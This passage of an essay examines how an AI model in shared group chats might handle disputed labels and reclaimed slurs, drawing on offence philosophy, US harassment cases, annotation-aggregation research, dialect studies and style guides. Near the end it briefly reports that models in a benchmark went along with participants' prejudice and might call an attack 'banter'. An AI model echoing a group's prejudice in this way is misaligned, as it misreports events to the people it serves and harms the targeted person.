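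Marcus can give reasons of this kind. Owen is his friend and knows what the word means to him, and if they work together, Marcus can't avoid hearing it. The person who objects to "my husband" can say only that he dislikes hearing about gay marriages. Asking for a reason therefore removes some of the worst vetoes. But it requires someone to judge the reasons, and people who have been bullied may not want to explain themselves to a chatbot. For a word with an easy substitute, the assistant can accept the objection without asking for a reason.

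The objection should also apply only to the shared conversation. Suppose Marcus is upset to learn that Owen still makes the joke in another chat. Brubaker quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's warning that, if offence at the mere knowledge of an act counted, people would be free only to do "those things to which no one seriously objects". Under Feinberg's tests, Marcus has little claim over a chat he never reads.

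Simpson raises another problem, that regulating offence may produce more of it. He distinguishes an immediate feeling of aversion from a more lasting one that people dwell on and that depends on how they interpret what happened. If a community drops a word after every complaint, members may start to dwell on remarks they would otherwise have soon forgotten. Simpson offers this as a conjecture about law, and it may apply less to Marcus, who learned to hate the word at school rather than from a rule about offence. It is a better argument against inviting people to report every word that bothers them.

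When an assistant chooses its own words, it lacks many of the interests that Feinberg weighs on the speaker's side. It has no sexuality to express and no old friendship that depends on rude jokes. So even a moderate objection from Marcus is a good reason for the assistant to avoid the f-word in a birthday invitation. Accuracy can still matter, for example when Tom needs to know exactly what someone said.

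### What does harassment law require?

American courts have faced a similar question about offensive conduct at work. Joseph Oncale said that other men on his oil platform crew had sexually humiliated him and threatened him with rape. The lower courts held that a man couldn't sue over harassment by male colleagues under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services*, Justice Scalia (1998) wrote that courts should judge the severity of harassment from the viewpoint of a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances.

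Scalia gave the example of a football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field. This doesn't make the player's workplace abusive, but the coach's secretary could reasonably find the same act abusive in the office. The standard therefore takes account of local habits without excusing everything a group is used to.

An earlier Supreme Court ruling, from 1993, also requires the employee to have personally found the workplace abusive. The employee's sincere distress is therefore necessary but not sufficient under federal law, while it is sufficient under the most-sensitive-party rule. The difference makes sense because a court can order an employer to pay damages, whereas an assistant that follows the rule only has to use another word.

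People can disagree about how much of the plaintiff's background the phrase "in the plaintiff's position" covers. A reasonable colleague might shrug off Owen's joke, a reasonable gay colleague might not, and a reasonable gay colleague who had Marcus's experiences at school probably wouldn't. Adding more of Marcus's history makes the reasonable person more like Marcus, until the standard is the same as the most-sensitive-party rule.

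### The case of Brandi Johnson

A New York case tested whether a speaker's race could excuse a slur. Brandi Johnson, a Black woman, worked for STRIVE East Harlem, which helps people on low incomes find and keep jobs. Rob Carmona was its founder and president. CBS News' *Use of "N-word" among blacks on trial in N.Y. case* described him as black, and the judge as a dark-skinned Puerto Rican man.

In March 2012 Johnson secretly recorded Carmona repeatedly calling her the n-word while he criticised her and another woman. When she said she was really offended, he used the word again. In *Johnson v. Strive East Harlem Employment Group*, Judge Harold Baer (2014) recounts her testimony that she cried in the bathroom for about 45 minutes afterwards. Her lawyer sent STRIVE a draft complaint in April, and in June STRIVE told her it was ending her employment.

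Carmona testified that he had used the word "out of love", to motivate Johnson to improve. According to the ABA Journal, he said it had "multiple contexts" in the Black and Latino communities and could express either anger or love. This resembles Hom's example of Latino speakers who use the reclaimed word with African Americans without causing offence. STRIVE employees also testified that Johnson had used the word at work, including about her son, which she denied. Even if she had, using it about her own son didn't invite her boss to criticise her with it.

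The jury found that Carmona and STRIVE had created a hostile workplace, discriminated against Johnson when STRIVE dismissed her, and retaliated against her for complaining. It awarded her $250,000 in compensation, plus punitive damages of $25,000 from Carmona and $5,000 from STRIVE. Baer upheld the verdict, writing that "under no circumstances that I can conceive of" would it be acceptable to call a subordinate the n-word. But he considered the compensation too high, and told Johnson to accept $128,109.59 or face a new trial on damages. The sum was $38,109.59 for pay she had already lost, $10,000 for future pay and $80,000 for emotional distress. He did not change the punitive damages.

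The case is weaker evidence about slurs than the headlines suggested. The verdict also covered the dismissal, the retaliation and Carmona's remarks about women, so nobody can say how much of the money was for the word. The jury applied New York City's human rights law, under which employees can win more easily than under Title VII. An employee only has to show that her employer treated her less well, at least partly because of a characteristic such as race or gender. The severity of the treatment affects only the damages, unless the employer proves that a reasonable victim of discrimination would see nothing more than "petty slights and trivial inconveniences", in which case it isn't liable.

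Owen's joke is very different from Carmona's tirade. Carmona was Johnson's superior, aimed the word at her and repeated it after she objected, whereas Owen applied the word to himself among friends. But the case shows that belonging to the group and claiming to mean the word affectionately don't guarantee protection in court. The catering company would be unwise to let its assistant call an employee a slur because colleagues use it fondly, especially if that employee had already complained.

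### How much should one strong objection count?

A reasonable-person standard gives one answer for everyone, but an assistant that knows how each participant feels could combine their reactions. Suppose ten people rate how offensive they find two words, from 0 to 10. Nine don't mind word A, but the tenth finds it very offensive. All ten find word B slightly offensive.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
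| Rating from each of the first nine people | 0 | 2 |
| Rating from the tenth person | 8 | 2 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 2 |
| People who prefer the word | 9 | 1 |
| Worst rating | 8 | 2 |

An assistant that minimises average offence or follows a majority vote chooses A. One that minimises the worst rating chooses B. This last method is a softer version of the most-sensitive-party rule. If any rating above 0 counts as an objection, the strict rule forbids both words, because everyone slightly dislikes B. The softer version always leaves at least one word to use, though two words can tie.

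The average also depends on the size of the group. With n people, the average for word A is 8/n. In a group of four it is 2, the same as for word B, while in a group of 100 it is only 0.08. Averaging therefore protects Marcus less with every new member who doesn't mind the joke, even though the word hurts him just as much. Minimising the worst rating protects him equally in a group of any size.

But that method can also place too great a burden on everyone else. If the tenth person rated A at 3 instead of 8, the assistant would still choose B, and nine people would put up with a word they disliked to spare one person a slightly worse one. Squaring the ratings before adding them up is a compromise. In the original example, A gets 64 and B gets 40, so the assistant chooses B. If the tenth rating falls to 3, A gets only 9, so the assistant chooses A. The choice changes when the tenth rating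 is √40, or about 6.3, so one person's objection can outweigh nine mild preferences only if it is strong.

All of these methods assume that people report their feelings honestly and mean the same thing by an 8. Under the squared rule, someone who feels a 3 can get their way by claiming an 8. In a real chat, the assistant would have messages like Marcus's instead of numbers, and it would have to guess how strongly he feels.

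### Could a jury decide?

Researchers who build moderation classifiers face the same choice when annotators disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposed making the choice explicit. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator then decides who should sit on an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men, or twelve people with four seats reserved for the group the comment is about. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median of those averages.

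They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, the moderators included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data implied. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, which shows that the outcome can depend on whose ratings count. It doesn't show that the new decisions were better, since the annotators had no agreed answer to compare them with.

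On a five-level scale, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. That is a clear improvement, but the error is still too large to settle what a particular person, such as Marcus, would find offensive.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to how the targeted group would react. Its model predicts which group a text may be about and how individual annotators would rate the text, then combines these predictions to estimate how members of that group would rate it. A moderator could use this to find texts that most people consider harmless but members of the targeted group don't.

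Giving the targeted group more weight helps most when its members agree. Suppose a jury of twelve compares words A and B from the example above, with four seats reserved for gay jurors. If those four rate A at 8 and the other eight rate it at 0, A averages about 2.7 and B wins with its lower average of 2. But if the gay jurors split like Owen and Marcus, with two rating A at 8 and two at 0, A averages only about 1.3 and wins. Reserving seats gives gay people more influence as a group, but the two who object to A still lose.

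More recently, researchers have tried to preserve such differences of opinion. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how they agree with each other, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) covers how to model annotators' disagreement and evaluate those models. Clustering by agreement could put Owen and Marcus in different groups even though both are gay, which would describe their dispute better than demographic categories do. An assistant would still have to decide which group to follow.

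### Why treat age differently?

OpenAI once deployed something close to a most-sensitive-party rule in ChatGPT's group chats, which it began testing in November 2025 and which let up to twenty people share a conversation with the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), if anyone under 18 used a group chat, ChatGPT automatically reduced exposure to sensitive content for everyone in it. One teenager could therefore change what nineteen adults saw. OpenAI says it is retiring group chats to simplify ChatGPT, so their retirement isn't evidence that the safeguard failed.

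Age is a better basis for such a rule than taste because the assistant can check a fixed condition, whether a participant is under 18. People can lie about their age, but they can't extend the rule to a new word by complaining about it. Two teenagers in the same chat also trigger the same safeguard, whereas the assistant can't satisfy both of two adults who object to each other's preferred names.

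Consent matters too. OpenAI required people to accept an invitation before joining a group chat, and let them see who was in it and leave at any time. Adults who stay in a chat full of crude jokes have arguably accepted some risk of offence. We usually hold children to such choices less strictly, because they may not foresee what they are agreeing to or feel able to leave. Adults also have duties to protect other people's children, but no such duties to cater to other adults' tastes.

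Even so, Feinberg would probably have wanted evidence that the words do children real harm. In a 1978 case about a George Carlin comedy routine called "Filthy Words", the US Supreme Court upheld the government's power to keep indecent language off the radio when children were likely to be listening. Feinberg criticised the decision because he doubted that brief exposure to obscene words could do much to a child's character. His argument is weaker for slurs, which can teach children contempt for a group or make the children targets themselves.

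A rule based on age can also go too far. A gay sixteen-year-old may have heard the f-slur at school and want to ask what it means, or whether he should report the boy who said it. If the assistant couldn't discuss the word because it had to reduce sensitive content, it couldn't answer him, even though the rule is meant to protect children like him.

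## What should the assistant itself say when participants disagree?

Owen and Marcus may never agree about what Owen can say, but the assistant can still choose its own words. It can wish Owen a happy birthday or explain how to rescue burnt rice without using the f-word. The choice is harder when a user talks in a way that seems to invite the word, or when somebody asks the assistant to describe the disagreement.

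### Do people want an assistant to talk the way they do?

A designer might expect Owen to like an assistant that uses his slang. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, which LGBTQ+ people in the United States use among themselves.

Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details, then answered difficult questions, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An assistant offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The suggestions left out the answer, so participants had to decide based only on the assistant's manner.

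The table covers the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised which variety the assistant was using. The numbers are effect sizes (d), the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Speakers of African American English | Speakers of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | More often from the standard assistant (0.12) | No clear difference (0.08) |
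| Trust | Higher for the standard assistant (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for the standard assistant (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower with the standard assistant (0.21) | Lower with the standard assistant (0.25) |
| Feeling of connection | No clear difference | Stronger with the slang assistant (0.23) |
| Overall preference | The standard assistant (0.44) | No clear difference |

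Basoah and colleagues predicted that, on every measure, people would favour the assistant that talked like them. Only one of the twelve results matched this prediction. Most of the effects were small, though, and people's comments varied widely. One speaker of queer slang wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another said that even people who use the slang don't talk like that constantly. Some speakers of African American English thought the assistant was mocking them, and one disliked the idea of AI using such language at all, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

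Bad imitation may explain part of this reaction. GPT-4 produced the queer slang by impersonating celebrities such as RuPaul, which can easily lead to caricature. The experiment also used single messages and didn't test slurs. But if "diva" from an assistant irritates a fair number of the people it is meant to please, a slur like the f-word would probably irritate more.

In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), twelve students who regularly use African American English rated chatbots that wrote in either standard English or one of three strengths of the dialect. The standard version scored best on every characteristic, and ratings generally fell as the dialect got stronger. In speech, however, eight raters preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, particularly when it read out standard English. The raters judged conversations between a chatbot and somebody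 else, which makes the results less useful for a private assistant, but Marcus is also an observer when he reads the assistant's reply to Owen.

Better imitation may not remove the objection. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) had 228 Black Americans judge text in African American English, and the participants rated the models' versions about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. In a separate survey, 104 Black Americans considered seven situations, from customer service to text messages. They tended to want mainstream English in formal settings and the option to switch in casual ones. They found automatic matching more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere.

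This kind of setting suits a private conversation. If one person changes it in a shared channel, that affects what everyone reads, so it seems fairer to apply the change only to the assistant's private replies to that person. This is a judgement, since Sandoval and colleagues didn't ask about groups.

### Do assistants copy their users anyway?

An assistant may pick up a contested term even if nobody designed it to. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much ChatGPT and its users adopt each other's words in real conversations. For a given noun, the score is

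P(reply contains the noun, given that the previous message did) − P(reply contains the noun)

If a noun appears in 10% of all replies but in 54% of replies to messages that contain it, the score is 0.44. For common nouns in English, ChatGPT averaged 0.442 and its users averaged 0.141. People talking to each other scored between 0.10 and 0.13.

Some of the gap probably comes from the assistant's task of answering questions. Someone who asks about a car gets an answer about a car, then moves on to something else. The conversations also involved old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, the names of groups are often nouns, so the result is a reason to check how an assistant uses them. If Luis asks about "Latinos" and Carmen asks about "Latinxs", the assistant could copy each person's term and appear to agree with both in the same channel.

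Assistants copy dialect much less than they copy spelling. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent chatbots the same request in standard English and in several other varieties. They scored the replies from 0, if the replies didn't differ, to 1, if they differed as much as the requests did. Five deployed chatbots scored no more than 0.009 for African American English, but between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, with scores of up to 0.502.

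A model can recognise a dialect without using it as often as its speakers do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), the best model detected five grammatical features of the dialect with an F1 score of 0.91. When it continued speakers' conversations, only 5% of its replies contained any of these features, compared with 14% of the real speakers' turns.

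De Timmerman and colleagues want models to adapt without being told, because otherwise people who already face discrimination have to ask for equal treatment. Sandoval's respondents mostly wanted to choose for themselves. Both positions are reasonable for grammar, where a wrong guess is awkward, but misjudging whether to use a reclaimed slur is insulting. The assistant should therefore wait to be invited before using one, and in a group, one person's invitation may not be enough.

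Training a model to adapt to users' dialects can also affect people who never wanted it to. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on up to 60,000 extra examples that favoured replies in dialect. With all 60,000, it matched dialect speakers more, but it also started using dialect in replies to people who had written standard English. A more balanced set of examples avoided this.

### Should an assistant repeat a user's own label?

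The woman in the support group calls herself queer because "bisexual" doesn't fit. Suppose she asks the assistant, "As a queer woman, what should I ask a new doctor?" A reply that begins "As a bisexual woman" would replace her description with a wrong one. Even "As an LGBTQ+ individual" could suggest that the word she chose is shameful. Using her word shows that the assistant took in what she said about herself.

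The case against repeating the word is stronger for Owen. The assistant may not know whether "I'm such a f—" is a joke about rice or real self-contempt after a break-up, and if it is self-contempt, repeating the word would confirm the insult. Other people may also be reading, and Owen's friends, who take the joke as friendly from him, wouldn't take it that way from a program.

Often the assistant can avoid the question. Owen's request for a recipe doesn't require a label for him, so the assistant can just call him "you". The doctor question may need a label, and outsiders can generally use "queer". A sensible default is to repeat a self-label if the answer needs one and people outside the group commonly use it respectfully, and otherwise to leave it out without offering a correction.

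Ghostwriting is different because the user is the speaker. If Owen asks for help with a stand-up routine in which he calls himself the f-word, his audience will hear the word from him. The assistant can leave it in and fix the timing of the joke, unless a rule forbids the word.

### What do style guides tell human writers?

The American Psychological Association (APA) publishes a style guide that researchers in many fields follow. Its *General Principles for Reducing Bias* tells authors to call people what they call themselves, and to accept that members of a group sometimes disagree about what to be called. It advises authors who aren't sure to ask the people concerned or consult groups that represent them.

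APA advises calling people what they call themselves, but makes an exception for slurs and stigmatising language. It says that when people use such language for themselves, authors should use "extreme caution before repeating this language", because repeating it can spread the stigma. So APA's advice doesn't justify an assistant calling Owen the f-word, even if he uses it for himself.

The Associated Press, an American news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms use, recommends asking people whether they prefer "autistic person" or "person with autism", and mixing the two forms if the writer can't find out. An assistant could do the same on an autism forum where participants disagree. Each side will see a term it dislikes, but neither can reasonably say that the assistant has adopted the other side's preferred term.

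AP is stricter about "Latinx". Its entry, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison reproduces, limits the word to quotations, names of organisations and people who request it, and calls for a short explanation. A version from WashU includes a model sentence: "Hernandez prefers the gender-neutral term Latinx." The Trans Journalists Association's stylebook, which Equity Language Commons quotes, also tells writers to use the word only for people who use it themselves. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Usage and Grammar* is more favourable, calling "Latinx" an essential gender-neutral alternative for many people.

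Together, the guides suggest using Ana's own term for Ana and a widely accepted term for the group, and putting a disputed word in quotation marks when the word itself is the subject. This is good advice for most of what an assistant writes. But AP's explanation makes Hernandez's choice look odd, because nobody writes that Hernandez "prefers the term Latino".

Terms can gain or lose acceptance over time. The Columbia Journalism Review recalls that AP's 2006 stylebook limited "African-American" to proper names, quotations and people who described themselves that way, almost exactly as AP now limits "Latinx". The Diversity Style Guide, as quoted by Equity Language Commons, considers both "Black" and "African American" generally acceptable. An assistant that learned its vocabulary from old guides could enforce a preference that has since disappeared.

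The guides also assume that an author is writing about people for a general readership. They don't explain what to do when two people in the same conversation each reject the other's word. APA's *Inclusive Language Guide* (2023) comes closest, accepting that people may disagree on language and that there may be no perfect solution.

### Which replies are available?

An assistant in the middle of a dispute has roughly six options, and it can combine them.

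| Reply | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use a neutral term without comment | Some precision, and sometimes a clumsier sentence | The word itself is the subject, or every term belongs to one side |
| Use each person's own term | Consistency, since readers may think two names mean two groups | The text is about the whole group, or someone's own term is a slur |
| Name the disagreement | Space, and it draws attention to a quarrel people may want to forget | One person is simply attacking another |
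| Ask | Time, and it puts the objector on the spot | Nobody has the authority to answer, or people have already answered |
| State a rule that applies | The losing side gets no hearing | The rule is vague, or the assistant made it up |
| Stay out | Someone may feel abandoned | Somebody has asked a direct question, or the word is part of a threat |

A neutral term is usually the best place to start, because it takes few words and nobody has to defend themselves. The main risk is that it can look like a silent correction. If Hannah asks for a message about "Owen's f-word joke" and gets one about "Owen's inappropriate remark", the assistant has replaced her wording with a judgment of the joke. "Owen's joke about the rice" would have been neutral.

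Asking someone how they feel about a word can be the worst option in a group, even though it sounds considerate. If Marcus has already objected, "Marcus, are you comfortable with this word?" makes him repeat his objection in front of the people who disagreed with it. The assistant should use the answer he has already given. Questions work better when they are about the task, such as who approves the invitation, or when the assistant can ask privately.

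An assistant that says "that language isn't allowed here" when nobody has banned it is presenting its own preference as someone else's decision. It would do better to say "I'd rather not write that word out", which participants can argue with.

No experiment has compared these six replies in a real group dispute, so this ranking is a judgement about their likely costs.

### What if every term takes a side?

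Some disputed terms have no neutral alternative. People in Northern Ireland call one city either Derry or Londonderry, and the choice often signals whether the speaker is a nationalist or a unionist. An assistant writing directions can call it "the city" after the first mention, but it has to use a name at least once so that readers can find the place on a map.

The assistant can write both names once, as "Derry/Londonderry". One name has to come first, and alphabetical order, which APA suggests for ordering groups, at least gives a nonpolitical reason for the choice. The assistant can use the owner's choice in a document that belongs to one person, and in a shared document it can attribute each name to the person who uses it.

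Describing people is harder than naming a city. Instead of "TERF" or "gender-critical feminist", the assistant could write "feminists who think that women's spaces should depend on sex rather than gender identity". Some of their opponents will say this leaves out hostility towards trans people, and some of their supporters will dislike the words "gender identity". If participants dispute this description too, the assistant can quote how each side describes itself and attribute each quotation. This is long-winded, but there may be no better option.

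### What should Tom's summary say?

Tom wants to know what he missed. In the friends' private chat, the assistant could write:

> Owen burnt the rice and jokingly called himself an anti-gay slur. Marcus asked him not to use that word here, because boys at his school used to shout it at him. Hannah said it was Owen's word and he was only talking about himself. They haven't agreed about it.

The assistant can call the word a slur without settling the quarrel in Marcus's favour, because the label describes the word's history. Owen would hardly deny that history, since his joke partly depends on it. Tom can tell from "jokingly" and "himself" that nobody was attacking anyone. If Tom wants the exact wording, the assistant can point him to the original message, where he can read it in context without Marcus having to see it again.

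The summary involves several choices, and they don't all have the same support.

| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Reporting all three positions | The messages themselves |
| Leaving out the word | Partly evidence: overhearing the slur lowered gay listeners' mood in the Polish experiment, but nobody has tested summaries |
| Not calling the word "reclaimed" | Evidence: annotators from the targeted group hardly agreed on which uses of the f-word were reclaimed |
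| Including Marcus's reason | Judgement: he gave it to a chat that Tom belongs to, and without it he might seem fussy |
| Not deciding who was right | Judgement: Tom didn't ask, and a verdict would make the assistant a fifth participant |

If Tom asked for a version to forward to his sister, the assistant should leave out Marcus's reason, because Marcus told his friends, not their families, about school. "Owen and Marcus disagreed about a joke" would be enough.

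### What should it say in other disputes?

Carmen has asked the assistant to write "Latinx" throughout the invitation, and Luis has asked for "Latino". A silent choice would please whoever wrote last. The assistant could reply:

> You've asked for different words, so I haven't changed the wording yet. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 54% of Hispanic adults preferred "Hispanic" as the group's name, 30% preferred "Latino" and 1% "Latinx". Supporters of "Latinx" want a name that includes people who aren't men or women. All five guests are from El Salvador, so "Salvadoran guests" might suit everyone. Who has the final say on the invitation?

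The percentages are evidence, but the decision to let the invitation's owner choose is a judgement. The reply is rather long for a one-word edit, so the assistant shouldn't repeat it if the same two people disagree again. If Ana is speaking at the event, the programme can call her Latinx even if the invitation uses a different word for the guests.

In a book club's chat, Joan and Priya are arguing about changing rooms. Joan asks the assistant to confirm that "cis" is a slur, and Priya asks it to confirm that "TERF" isn't. As in other metalinguistic negotiations, a dictionary won't end the argument. The assistant could write:

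> People disagree about both words. "Cis" means "not transgender". Many people use it as a plain description, though some of those it describes find it insulting. "TERF" stands for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist". Some people use it to name a position, but many of those they apply it to consider it abuse. Joan has objected to both, so I won't use either for her. Would it help if I set out the main arguments about changing rooms?

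Priya might complain that this gives in to Joan, but she can still call herself cis, and the assistant can still call her that and explain the word to anyone who asks. Joan might complain that the assistant didn't call "cis" a slur. Each woman can choose the name for herself but not the other's vocabulary. The assistant also doesn't say that the two words are equally insulting, because that would require evidence about how people use them. If Priya had written "shut up, TERF", the assistant could say that she was using the word as an insult in that message, whatever it means elsewhere.

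A translation leaves the assistant less freedom. Suppose Marcus receives a message in Spanish from a neighbour and asks what it means:

> It says, "I know where you live, f—." The last word is a harsh anti-gay slur in Spanish, and he is aiming it at you. I've shortened the English word, but I can write out both versions in full if you need them, for example for the police.

The assistant keeps the force of the slur, as an accurate translation must, and says whom it targets. It shortens the word because he has said how it affects him, and offers the full text because a police report should be exact. His request to Owen was about jokes among friends, so the assistant should not take it to mean that he never wants to see evidence of a threat.

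### What would change the reply?

A binding rule changes the assistant's wording more than its account of events. Suppose the friends work for the catering company, which, as the operator, has told the assistant not to quote slurs or name them in any form. Tom's summary might then begin:

> Owen made a joke about himself, and Marcus asked him not to use one of the words in it again. Company rules don't let me name the word.

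Tom learns less, but he knows why. The assistant shouldn't use the rule as an excuse to leave out the disagreement, because the company restricted a word, not the subject.

When someone objects to a term the assistant uses for them, the assistant should usually change it at once. If the programme calls Ana Latinx and she says she now uses Latina, the assistant should switch to Latina without asking why. The style guides support this, and the change takes almost no effort. People have less authority over how the assistant describes what they did. If Owen objects to the word "slur" in the summary, the assistant can write that he "jokingly called himself the anti-gay f-word". If he asks it to leave out Marcus's objection, it should refuse, because the summary would then be false.

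A targeted attack calls for a different kind of summary. Suppose Owen answers Marcus's request by calling him the f-word:

> Marcus asked Owen to stop calling himself an anti-gay slur. Owen then used the same word against Marcus.

When one participant has aimed a slur at another, it would be misleading for the assistant to summarise the exchange as "They disagreed about a word" or to write a balanced paragraph about reclamation. There is some evidence for treating this case separately, because the QueerReclaimLex annotators judged some in-group uses harmful when the author aimed the slur at someone else. The assistant has to judge how bluntly to say in a summary that the slur was aimed at someone.

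Developers should test this version in particular, because the models in SDARE-Bench often went along with the prejudice of the people present. A model that does the same might call Owen's attack "banter" because Hannah did.

### Can an assistant follow who said what?

All of these replies assume the assistant has understood the thread. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, using 50 real Chinese group chats with 80,299 messages, where a deployed assistant was already taking part. One group had planned to leave on 1 May and then moved the trip to 30 April. When a member later asked for a reminder about tickets, the assistant had to use the new date to reply well, without being told that anything had changed.

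With the whole chat history available, models scored 0.505 out of 1 on requests that depended on one fact from the chat. The score fell to 0.303 when an earlier and a later message conflicted. In the same setup, models were better at recalling facts than at acting on them, scoring 0.570 on direct questions about the history and 0.431 on requests for help. An assistant could therefore answer correctly that Marcus dislikes the word and still spell it out in Tom's summary.

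The conflicts in this test had right answers because the group had accepted the new date, but Owen and Marcus haven't settled anything. An assistant that has learned to look for the latest version might treat Hannah's defence, which came after Marcus's objection, as the group's decision. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which memory systems designed for one user mixed up speakers or overwrote earlier statements. In our chat, such a system could tell Tom that Marcus defended the joke.

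Working out what people think is another source of error. For Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, GPT-4.1 read simulated negotiations and inferred each speaker's attitude from what they wrote. Human annotators accepted 83.5% of these inferences, rejected 11% and weren't sure about the rest. If each inference has an 83.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting Owen, Marcus and Hannah all right is

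0.835³ ≈ 0.58

Newer models probably do better, and Marcus states his view more plainly than most negotiators do. But a summary that misreports even one of the three could restart the quarrel.

Neither test shows whether a model can tell whom a slur is aimed at, since both concern things like trips and contracts. Even in-group human annotators agreed little on that question when they saw posts without the thread. A developer could test it by writing fifty short threads, each in several versions where the speaker aims the same word at himself, aims it at a friend, or only quotes it. If the assistant's summaries don't change with the target, it isn't ready to summarise such disputes.

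### When should it step in without being asked?

Liu and colleagues also tested AI mediators that decide when to speak. They simulated the participants with language models and took the cases from negotiation training materials at Harvard Law School. In the hardest setting, where everyone held firm positions, agreement rose by 10.65 percentage points with a mediator designed to detect social and emotional problems, and by 7.01 points with a generic one. The first mediator also reacted faster.

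More agreement is a poor goal for our chat, because the quickest way to get it might be to persuade Marcus to drop his objection. It makes more sense for a drug contract, where both companies want a deal. The simulated negotiators also had no memories of school, which may affect how people in our chat react.

A mediator needs to know how strongly people feel, and *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to record it. Its simulated travellers sort their preferences into "must", "prefer", "avoid" and "reject", and mostly keep them private until the assistant asks. Marcus's objection to the f-word looks like a "reject", while Hannah's dislike of asterisks is probably an "avoid". Fewer than 12% of the travel plans in this test were valid, but that measure counts problems with transport, lodging and schedules, so it doesn't show that models failed to handle the disagreements.

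Because there is so little evidence from real groups, the assistant should normally wait until someone asks before commenting. An uninvited comment on Owen's joke would sound like a reprimand, and Marcus has already spoken for himself. Waiting is riskier when the word comes with a threat, so an operator that wants the assistant to act on threats should assign it that role in advance and tell the members. Even without that role, the assistant can help Marcus privately if he asks how to report a message.
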